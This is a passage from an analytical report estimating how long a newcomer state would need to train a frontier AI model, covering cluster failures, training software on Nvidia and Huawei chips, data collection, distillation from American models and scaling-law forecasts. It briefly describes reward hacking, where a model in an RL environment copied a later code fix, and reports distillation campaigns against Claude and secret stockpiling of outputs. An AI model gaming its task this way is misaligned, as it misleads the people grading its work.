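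| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 7.7 minutes | 26% |
| 3 hours | 5.4 seconds | 5.7 minutes | 3% |
| 30 minutes | 5.4 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 8% |

The 5.4-second pause in the last two rows was measured at Argonne. Saving a model with 20 billion weights there had stopped training for 23.6 seconds, until Foreman shortened the pause by copying the checkpoint into the servers' memory first and writing it to storage in the background. An early version of this crashed the job because the background writing competed with training for the network. ByteDance saves after every step and loses less than 0.9% of training time by doing so.

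The formula leaves out the time spent restarting. Ten-minute restarts take up about another 6% of the time if failures come every three hours, and up to another 33% if they come every half hour. Once saving is fast, most of the remaining loss comes from restarts. Kokolis and colleagues calculated that, at the failure rate of their more reliable cluster, a 100,000-chip run could stay productive 90% of the time only if it saved about every two minutes and restarted in about two minutes.

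### Errors that raise no alarm

A chip can also return a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the chips pool their results at every step, one bad result can reach every copy of the model. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found effects ranging from harmless noise to sudden jumps in the model's error and permanent drift in its weights.

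Silent corruption is rare on any one machine but common in a large cluster. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports second-hand that it affects about one in 1,000 machines at Meta, and that large training runs have one event every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption. In Meta's later 32,000-chip job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, all of which Meta traced to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. ByteDance once needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

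If a team catches a bad update straight away, it can repeat the latest step and lose little work. This worked well for Altenbernd and colleagues on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But detectors still miss many errors. The one in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught just 63% of the errors that the researchers planted in one small model and 71% in another, though it raised only one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught little more than 40% of errors that affected only ten numbers. If corruption goes unnoticed for weeks, the team may have to return to a checkpoint from before it began and repeat everything since.

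### Training in several places

Clusters of this size often need more than one building. Meta's 98,000 H100s were spread over four buildings. Si and colleagues report that messages take about 30 times as long between buildings as within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, where chips can exchange data constantly, and sends only the pooled results of each step between buildings. Some companies have used more than one campus. Google trained its Gemini models across multiple sites, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

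A state with 20,000 chips at each of five sites might therefore be able to train one model on all 100,000. It could avoid building a single huge data centre, but would need fast links between the sites and software that tolerates the delay. With Meta's method, each site also needs enough chips for a full copy of the model, which was about 8,200 H100s for a model with several trillion weights. Anyone estimating breakout time should add up the chips at sites with fast links between them, even if no single site looks large enough.

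### What a builder can buy

A builder can pay other companies to do most of the physical work. Much of the labour for Imbue's rewiring, cooling and repairs came from the AI-chip rental company Voltage Park, the server maker Dell, the data-centre company H5, and Nvidia. A builder that rents a finished cluster from a cloud provider can skip nearly all of this work. Some of the software is free, including Meta's communication code and Imbue's scripts for checking servers.

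The ability to diagnose failures during a run is harder to buy, because the cause is often in the builder's own code. Over one month of large jobs at ByteDance, the infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs that engineers traced, but the company's own code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, where a program tries to use memory it should not touch. A cloud provider can replace a broken server, but it may not know whether a crash came from the server or from a change the customer made.

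Teams get better at running a cluster as they gain experience with it. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the phone maker vivo, describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers fixed recurring faults and excluded machines with a history of trouble. Contractors who have run other large clusters could speed up this process, but they would still have to find the weak machines in the new cluster.

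If the building and power are ready and contractors are willing to help, a first cluster of 100,000 chips would probably take several months to become reliable. If the builder starts from an empty site, nine to 18 months seems more likely, since few builders will match Musk's pace. Small experiments can begin before the whole cluster works, so not all of this time delays the final training run. A state that has just broken an international agreement may lose its foreign contractors and its supply of spare parts. It would then have to repair servers from its own stock of parts, and its usable cluster could shrink during the run.

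## Training software and changing to other chips

A reliable cluster still needs software that divides the model among the chips and keeps them busy. For Nvidia chips, a builder can download most of this software free and adapt it within weeks or a few months. Getting software to work on other makers' chips can take much longer. In 2025 DeepSeek spent months trying to train a model on Huawei chips and gave up. By mid-2026, however, other Chinese companies had trained models on Chinese chips.

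### From chip to training run

The lowest layer of the software is made up of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers write them with the chipmaker's own tools, CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei, so a kernel for one maker's chips will not run on another's. A communication library moves results between chips. Nvidia's is NCCL, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes Huawei's HCCL as its counterpart. The training framework runs on top of both. It assigns parts of the model to chips, calls the kernels in the right order and saves checkpoints.

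Even moving between two generations of Nvidia chips can cause problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the American company Reflection, an attention kernel gave wrong results on the newer chips for the dimensions of the company's model, so Reflection changed the model to suit the kernel.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate system to coordinate the chips that generate attempts, the machines that grade them and the chips that update the weights. Some attempts take far longer than others, so the software has to start updating the weights before the slowest ones finish. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes China Telecom's system, which pauses unfinished attempts, installs the new weights and lets the attempts continue. Reflection needed a disposable computing environment for every attempt, and spread these environments across more than 20 clusters because one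 cluster could not start them fast enough.

### Splitting a model over many chips

By Foreman's figures, training takes about 16 GB of memory per billion weights: 4 GB for the weights, 4 GB for the corrections to them and 8 GB for running records that the update rule uses. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so the model would fill 14 of them before they stored any intermediate results. Builders combine several ways of dividing the work:

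- **Data parallelism** gives each copy of the model different training data and averages the corrections. It needs the least communication, but each copy has to fit in memory. Chips can save memory by each storing a slice of the model and fetching the rest when they need it.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides each layer's tables of weights between chips. The chips exchange partial results at every layer, so builders usually keep this within a server, where the links are fastest.
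- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different chips, like an assembly line. Later chips wait at the start of each step and earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages and m small batches, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1), or 27% for four stages and eight batches.
- **Expert parallelism** suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. Different chips hold different experts.

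For the 70-billion-weight model, a builder could split each layer among the eight chips of a server and spread the layers over four servers. Each of the 32 chips would then hold 35 GB and have 45 GB free for intermediate results. A cluster of 3,200 chips could train 100 copies of the model in parallel.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because the chips do little arithmetic for the amount of data they exchange. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) says that sending tokens to experts and back can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise it.

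### How software lengthens a run

Reflection's Beam model took much longer to pretrain than its chip count alone would suggest. Beam uses 23.4 billion weights per token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, Reflection's 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips would have finished in eight days, but the run took 21.9. Utilisation reached 21% when training ran steadily and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Interruptions and other uses of the cluster also took up 23% of the time.

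Better software could have made the same chips much faster. In Nvidia's own benchmark, a GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 trillion operations per second, 2.6 times the speed Reflection got from each chip. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reflection, since a benchmark does not have to keep running for weeks and Beam does less arithmetic per token. Reflection also trained mostly with 16-bit numbers, while Nvidia's framework supports faster 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

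The causes of low utilisation can be hard to find. One of Reflection's kernels occupied so much of each chip that the communication software could not run alongside it, and replacing the kernel cut the time per step by 10%. China Telecom found that background programs on the servers' ordinary processors were delaying the AI chips. Moving those programs out of the way raised training speed by 1% to 2% on 512 chips, but by 5% to 10% on 8,192.

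Utilisation usually falls after pretraining. When Reflection trained Beam on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, utilisation was 13.7%, and at 512,000 tokens it was 7.7%. Part of this fall occurs because Reflection doesn't count the arithmetic of attention (comparing each token with earlier ones), which grows with sequence length.

Reflection published how it divided its chips during reinforcement learning, but not their utilisation. It used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating attempts for each chip updating the weights. If the updating chips had run at 21% of their peak speed, as in pretraining, weight updates would have used only 3% to 4% of the whole group's peak speed. Generating attempts is also useful work, but the breakout formula does not count it. Reinforcement learning took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining, so an estimate based on pretraining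 alone would have missed most of the time Reflection's chips were busy.

### What a builder can download

Nvidia's free Megatron-Core framework supports all four forms of parallelism. On H100s it trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 trillion operations per second per chip, or 37% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply about a third of its chips' peak. Free software therefore gives a newcomer with Nvidia chips a good start on pretraining, though the leading laboratories keep their current software private and may have moved well ahead since GPT-4.

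Reflection began with an earlier version of Megatron and added free kernels for attention and for communication between the model's experts. It used SGLang, a free program for running models, to generate the attempts in its reinforcement learning. China Telecom combined SGLang with Slime, another free package, which coordinates the attempts and the weight updates.

The free packages lacked some parts that Reflection needed, so it wrote its own scheduler, a service for running test environments and a way of sending new weights to thousands of chips. It was still fixing the pretraining software during the run. Before the last fifth of the steps, it restarted with a collection of fixes, and the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73% to 92%.

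### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-documented case of a developer trying to switch from Nvidia. Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after it released R1 in January 2025. It never completed a successful training run on the chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, and R2 missed its planned May launch. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, blames unstable chips and slow links as well as immature software, and says DeepSeek lost "months of work".

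Huawei's own engineers were already doing better. In May 2025, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported 30% utilisation while training a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei had used simulations to choose a model shape that suited the hardware. DeepSeek had outside help from people who knew the chips, but this was evidently less effective than having a whole team who knew them.

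The clearest measurement of the software's effect comes from a Shenzhen project that further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The project used a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). With the open-source recipe, utilisation was 11.67%. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the engineers raised it to 34.22% on the same type of chip, which made training nearly three times as fast.

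Before the changes, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Each step also launched more than 200,000 separate computing kernels, over half of which finished within 20 millionths of a second, so the chips repeatedly paid the cost of starting a kernel and moving its data for very little arithmetic. The engineers rearranged the parallelism, merged small kernels and rewrote slow ones, partly with an AI agent. (*ForgeTrain* (2026) goes further and describes whole training frameworks written by AI for both Nvidia and Ascend chips.)

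Pretraining on Ascend has also progressed. China Telecom pretrained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. In tests on 1,024 chips, the company replaced pipeline parallelism with a form of data parallelism, stopped chips from duplicating part of the weight update and freed memory earlier. These changes cut the time per step from 36.4 seconds to 24.5. China Telecom had been training models on Ascend for years, so a newcomer is unlikely to find such improvements in its first few weeks.

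The largest success came from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. On 17 June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips. Two weeks later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that it had trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model beat GPT-5.5 on two software benchmarks but fell short of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from xyzlabs, reports that the model card lists no rollbacks to earlier checkpoints during pretraining. Meituan described the chips as domestic AI processors, so they may not be Huawei's.

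LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but it is weaker evidence of how long a newcomer would need, because Meituan's team had existed since 2023. Companies also publish their successes more readily than their failures, and DeepSeek's failure became known only through anonymous sources.

The next builder will start with better software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its kernels and communication library. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 in 2027. That would be about two years after the failed attempt, though DeepSeek could use Nvidia chips in the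 meantime, so it had less reason to hurry.

### Google's TPUs and other alternatives

Google, like Nvidia, has mature training software for its own chips, called TPUs. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs and has developed the chips, compiler and framework together for about a decade. In 2022 it reported 46% utilisation for PaLM, a model trained on 6,144 TPUs. A newcomer can download Google's JAX framework free, but would need to replace any kernels written in CUDA. People with TPU skills are also easier to find than people with Ascend skills, because several companies besides Google have trained large models on TPUs.

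Processors from the American company Cerebras avoid part of the problem. Each is the size of a whole silicon wafer, and the model's weights are kept in separate memory units. The Arabic-language model *Jais 2* (2026) used up to 64 Cerebras machines and needed only data parallelism. But it did not use them for reinforcement learning, so builders may still need a second type of chip for that stage.

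Training on less common chips also requires ongoing software maintenance. Foreman's team at Argonne trains on Intel chips with its own modified copy of a free framework. In seven weeks, it had to merge changes from the original framework 46 times and check each time that the results still matched. The team has finished two runs with 2 billion weights, but its 80-billion-weight model broke down within 14 steps because of a numerical problem. This may have had nothing to do with Intel's chips, but the team had fewer outside examples for comparison than it would have had with Nvidia's.

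### How much time the software adds

The table applies published utilisation figures to a run the size of Grok 4 on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes constant utilisation throughout the run and leaves out interruptions.

| Training job | Chips | Utilisation | Days for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's benchmark | H100 | 37% | 158 |
| Beam, steady pretraining | GB300 | 21% | 279 |
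| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend | 30% | 195 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open-source recipe | Ascend 910C | 11.67% | 501 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after optimisation | Ascend 910C | 34.22% | 171 |

A capable team with Nvidia chips would probably need one to three months to adapt a free framework and build a reinforcement learning system. It can do most of this while technicians test the cluster, so the software might delay the start of the final run by only two to six weeks. Inefficient software would add more time during the run. A team that got 21% utilisation instead of 35% would need almost four extra months on 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about three extra weeks on 500,000.

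For a team new to Ascend, six to twelve months of preparation seems more realistic, even with Huawei's help. Training would take 501 days at 11.67% utilisation, so a team that first spent almost 11 months improving the software would still finish sooner if it reached 34%. Experienced Ascend teams may need only a month or two for a new model, especially if its design resembles DeepSeek's and they can reuse the kernels released in September. A team using chips that nobody has used for a large training run should allow more than a year, and might fail, as DeepSeek did.

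## Data: collecting it, making it and copying it from stronger models

While engineers adapt the software, other staff can collect the training data. A newcomer can download trillions of tokens of clean pretraining text within days. Post-training needs far less data, but people have to write problems and build programs that grade the answers. Chinese developers have shortened this work by training on the outputs of American models. The US and Chinese governments are now in dispute over this practice.

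### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, a 2025 paper on cleaning such text, lists the usual problems with raw pages: menus, advertisements, duplicates and very uneven quality. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, described its solution in detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on its latest family of open models.

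Its engineers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots and extracted the readable text from each page. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English. They then removed duplicates, finding exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each document and near-copies by measuring how much text two documents shared. They also cut passages that recurred across the collection, such as page footers.

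| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Web pages in the crawl | 252.6 billion documents |
| After the simple rules | 38.8 billion documents |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion documents |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion documents |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents (8.14 trillion tokens) |
| With academic PDFs, code, maths and encyclopedias | 9.31 trillion tokens |
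| Final pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion tokens |

The engineers sorted the pool's web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels to choose the final mix. A small classifier scored each document's quality by comparing it with examples of helpful answers and ordinary web text. The final mix uses about half the web tokens, but repeats the code about three times and the maths pages more than four times.

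To choose the proportions, the engineers trained many tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would work best. Each model had 30 million weights and learned from 3 billion tokens. The engineers' rule of thumb was to train five models per category of text. For 24 topics, that means about 120 models and 6.5×10^19 FLOP, which would take a single H100 roughly two days at 35% utilisation.

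They then compared the chosen web mix with web text in its natural proportions, using models with a billion weights and equal training. The chosen mix reduced the average error on test answers by 0.056 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The chosen mix did worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. This comparison measures the benefit of choosing topics well, which is only part of what filtering does. In a separate test of quality filtering, models trained on the better-rated code beat models trained on the same amount of unfiltered code. But strict filtering wasn't always best. When the engineers needed a quarter of a large pool, repeating the best 5% and filling the rest with other good text worked better than taking the top quarter.

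Synthetic text, which AI models write or rewrite, is used mostly near the end of training. After the main run, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. One set consists of Reddit discussions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. Training on equal parts of this set and web text gave scores three points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, than training on the same amount of web text alone. Olmo 3's engineers kept only one of five types of synthetic text in Nvidia's Nemotron collection, because ordinary text worked better than the other four.

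Testing all this takes more judgement than computing time. The engineers tried 25 sources of maths data in 80 short training runs and kept five of the sources. If every run trained their smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, on 10 billion tokens, all 80 would have taken about 28 hours on the project's 1,024 H100s.

A newcomer can skip most of this by downloading the cleaned web text, which is 36.5 terabytes and would take about eight hours over a 10-gigabit connection. But a model with a trillion active weights might need 30 trillion tokens, and Olmo's whole pool has only 9.3 trillion. Training on the whole pool three times, including its low-quality text, would be a poor substitute for more text because the model learns less from each repetition.

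The newcomer can fill much of the gap with other languages, newer crawls, more code and synthetic text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that processed Common Crawl up to October 2025 with free software. The pipeline used adapted versions of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models to remove leftover advertisements and score each document for accuracy, clarity and depth. A competent data team could probably build something similar in one to three months.

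### Expert work and places to practise

Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, which are good answers or complete records of someone doing a task well. Developers also collect graded answers, where a person or another model marks which responses are better. Reinforcement learning then needs environments where the model can practise. An environment might be a copy of a company's code with a bug in it, or an imitation of a travel website. Each task in an environment also needs an instruction and a grader, such as a program that tests whether the bug is gone.

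Barber and Denain asked 18 people in the industry what these cost. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, though a very complex programming task can reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so a newcomer can save a lot by sharing its tasks with competitors.

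At those prices, 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million, compared with about $800 million to rent 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour for the 167-day Grok 4-sized run. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. Buying cheap, badly made tasks therefore wastes more money on computing than it saves.

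The interviewees discussed prices much more than build times, but the prices give a rough idea of the labour required. If an expert costs $100 an hour, including overheads, the price of a typical task covers 2 to 20 hours of work. At 10 hours each, 100,000 tasks would occupy 2,000 people full-time for three months. Data companies can recruit that many people, but one founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was much harder than finding them.

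Much of the checking is to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. In one programming environment, a model could look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

Tasks also have to suit the model's ability. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 64 attempts will all fail 27% of the time (0.98^64), and 128 attempts will all fail 8% of the time. Developers may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A newcomer who buys a competitor's old tasks may find many of them too hard at first and too easy later.

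Much of the building is ordinary programming. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, notes that AI companies outsource much of the work of copying websites because it is slow. AI coding tools can help, but one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people were using them to produce buggy websites that were useless for training.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can avoid much of this work through distillation. They send questions to a stronger model, keep the good answers and train their own model on them. These answers replace demonstrations that experts would otherwise have to write, and are especially useful if they include the reasoning.

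Copying from a stronger model takes little text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) calculates that DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller models with about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Training a 32-billion-weight model on those examples once would take about three days on eight H100s at 35% utilisation.

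But the smaller models were versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already pretrained. Distillation gave them R1's reasoning skills without replacing the much larger job of pretraining. How much they kept depended on their size and the test:

| Model | Active weights | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
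| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion weights scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. Anyone judging it by the easier maths test would greatly overestimate it.

The compute saving varies in the same way. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. It thinks a several-fold saving is possible across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence patchy. As part of that evidence, it says Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size using six times fewer tokens. Better filtering and other methods also helped, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold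 saving. Even that figure may be too high, because the improved Olmo 3.1 scored 57.5% on GPQA, against 67.3% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size.

Nobody has shown that a threefold saving in compute holds at the frontier. If it did, a builder with 100,000 H100s could train for about 111 days instead of the 334 needed to match GPT-6 Astra's compute. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute, and expects developers that use it to still need their own environments and reinforcement learning.

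### The dispute over American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train on the outputs of its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax, one of the three, had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

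Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At that peak rate, collecting 800,000 examples would take under seven hours. Companies also used Claude for other parts of post-training, with DeepSeek having it grade answers and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) having it write tasks, solutions and tests. A builder with access to a strong model can therefore save time on environments as well as demonstrations.

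That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The three US agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and said it greatly shortened their timelines. Some of the advisory's details may be unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025.

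China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate but objects to competitors using its models without permission.

The Chinese companies' gains from distillation are harder to establish than the copying itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's records are good evidence of large-scale copying, but not of how good the resulting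 models would have been without it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports restricting their access to chips.

Spending figures are also inconclusive. If copying had replaced most of a company's research, final training runs would probably take up a larger share of its research computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this share was higher at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. Copying seems to be one factor among several. The companies that distilled most heavily already knew how to pretrain large models, and a newcomer without that skill would gain much less from distillation.

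The best models may also become harder to access. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards interfered, and turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 model, which was not open to the general public. Michael Kratsios, a White House official quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

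A builder that expects to lose access to a stronger model can collect its outputs beforehand. Four billion tokens of text take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and 100 billion take up about 450 gigabytes. A state could stockpile these outputs in secret before breaking an agreement, which it could not do with computing time. The stockpile would lose value as better models appeared, but it would still be useful for reaching a fixed treaty threshold with a capable model.

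### What a newcomer has to make for itself

The times below are rough estimates for a well-funded builder that can hire foreign contractors.

| Data | How to get it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pretraining text | Download it | Days |
| Enough text for a frontier-sized run | Extend open datasets with free tools | 1 to 3 months |
| Demonstrations and graded answers | Buy them or copy a stronger model | 1 to 3 months |
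| Common maths and programming tasks | Download or buy them | 1 to 3 months |
| Environments for specialised work | Buy some and build the rest | 3 to 9 months |
| Tasks and graders adjusted to the builder's own model | Build and test them | 1 to 2 months after pretraining |

Most of this can happen while contractors build and test the cluster. Only the last item has to wait until the builder has its own model, and the team can practise on a smaller one first. Open datasets already include some distilled data. Olmo 3's, for example, contains reasoning from Google's Gemini as well as the questions written by GPT-4o mini.

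For a builder that starts early, data would therefore delay a working model by perhaps one or two months. A state that lost its contractors and its access to foreign models on the day it began might need six months or more to train its own experts and build enough environments. In the meantime it could pretrain on text it had already downloaded, so the more likely result is a model that knows a great deal but is weak at long practical tasks.

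## Training recipes and the experiments behind them

A builder with a working cluster, software and data still needs a training recipe, which developers work out mostly by experiment. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has made estimates, experiments and other research used several times as much computing as the final training runs. A newcomer can copy some of the results, but the published recipes are mostly for runs far below frontier size, and few include much detail about the data.

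### What a recipe contains

DeepSeek (2026) published an unusually detailed recipe in its report on the V4 models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. Each layer sends each token to six of 384 experts, plus one expert that handles every token. DeepSeek began training on passages of 4,000 tokens, then increased the length to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. At first the model compared each token with all the earlier ones in the passage. Later it used only a selection of them, which took less compute.

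The recipe also covers how the software changes the weights. DeepSeek's software processed up to 94.4 million tokens between updates, so training on 33 trillion tokens took at least about 350,000 updates. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. A rate that is too high can make training break down, and one that is too low wastes computing time. DeepSeek raised the rate over about the first 2,000 updates, kept it level for most of the run and cut it to a tenth of that level near the end.

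Post-training has its own recipe. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths, programming and following instructions, using good examples followed by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions.

Developers can't test all these choices at full size. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 167 days on 100,000 H100s, so trying ten learning rates one after another would take four and a half years. Developers therefore compare recipes on small models, predict how the best will perform at larger sizes, and check the predictions with trial runs before starting the final run.

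### Predicting a large run from small ones

The predictions come from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model gets larger and trains on more data. The usual form is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of their small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, researchers can also use the formula to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data.

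Marin, an open research project, tested this approach with a family of models called Delphi, all trained with one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) describes 81 small runs of 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP, the largest of which would take a single H100 about ten days. Marin used these runs to forecast the loss of a run of 10^23 FLOP, 333 times the size of the largest, and registered the forecast in advance. The large run trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the smaller models.

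To forecast a run of 10^27 FLOP by extrapolating over the same factor in compute, a builder would need smaller runs of up to 3×10^24 FLOP. Each of the largest would take about a day on 100,000 H100s.

The accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on how researchers fit the formula. *Meta Models* reports that Marin's forecasts for Delphi's seven larger runs missed by 0.018 on average. The standard formula, fitted to the same small runs, missed by 0.149, about eight times as much.

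In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of runs, including Delphi's and those for Meta's Llama 3. They looked for versions of the formula that matched the runs at least as well as the one the usual fitting method picks. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. They diverge because, over a narrow range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low value of E can look almost the same as one that falls quickly towards a high value. These are the extremes, and better fitting would rule out some of these versions. But a builder who planned a 167-day run and needed 14 times the compute would train for more than six years.

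Small experiments can also mislead because of badly chosen settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need more combinations because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

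The smallest of these models train in under an hour on one chip, so a newcomer could easily run 256 attempts. A newcomer that skips them probably doesn't know they matter. Even leading researchers have made expensive mistakes of this kind. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data. Lourie and colleagues recount that developers then trained several early language models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count the weights and how to tune the settings for each model size.

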